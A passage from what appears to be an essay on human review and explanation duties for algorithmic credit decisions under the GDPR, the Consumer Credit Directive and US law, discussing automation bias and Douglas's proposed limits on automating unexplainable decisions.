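Expertise probably helps, but the Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals too. A more accurate AI may also make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

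Human review can satisfy the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR. It can also let an organisation avoid the duty to explain in Article 15(1)(h), which doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. For most consumer loans, human review doesn't remove the duty to explain under the Consumer Credit Directive or American law.

A reviewer who makes her own decision from the file can state her reasons, and that would satisfy the duty. To make it more likely that she decides independently, the bank could have her write down her decision before she sees the model's recommendation. It could also include some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many she rejects. These measures would take up much of the time the bank hoped to save.

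### Don't automate what nobody can explain

Douglas would allow fully automated decisions only with readable models that also produce a clear explanation. He would not automate decisions at all when the outcome depends on what people choose to do, such as whether a borrower will repay a car loan or a student will drop out. Drawing on Narayanan and Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil*, he argues that such predictions are unreliable and that relying on them denies people the chance to act otherwise.

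The first of these rules is close to the CFPB's position in its withdrawn circulars, and it follows fairly directly from the duties. For data in tables, following it may reduce accuracy only slightly. The loss could be larger where the decision depends on text, and some applicants would be rejected whom a better model would have accepted.

The second rule is much harder to defend, because it would ban even a simple scorecard that applicants can understand and correct. A loan officer who decides by hand also has to predict whether the applicant will repay, and usually has no record of how often she is right.

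Douglas would still let complex models assist people, for example by suggesting factors to consider or showing how they decided similar cases. That is reasonable if the people then think for themselves. But if a ban on unexplainable automation exempted every decision with some human involvement, companies would be encouraged to add a reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends. The ban would work better if it covered every decision that draws strongly on a model's output, the test the CJEU already applies to credit scores.
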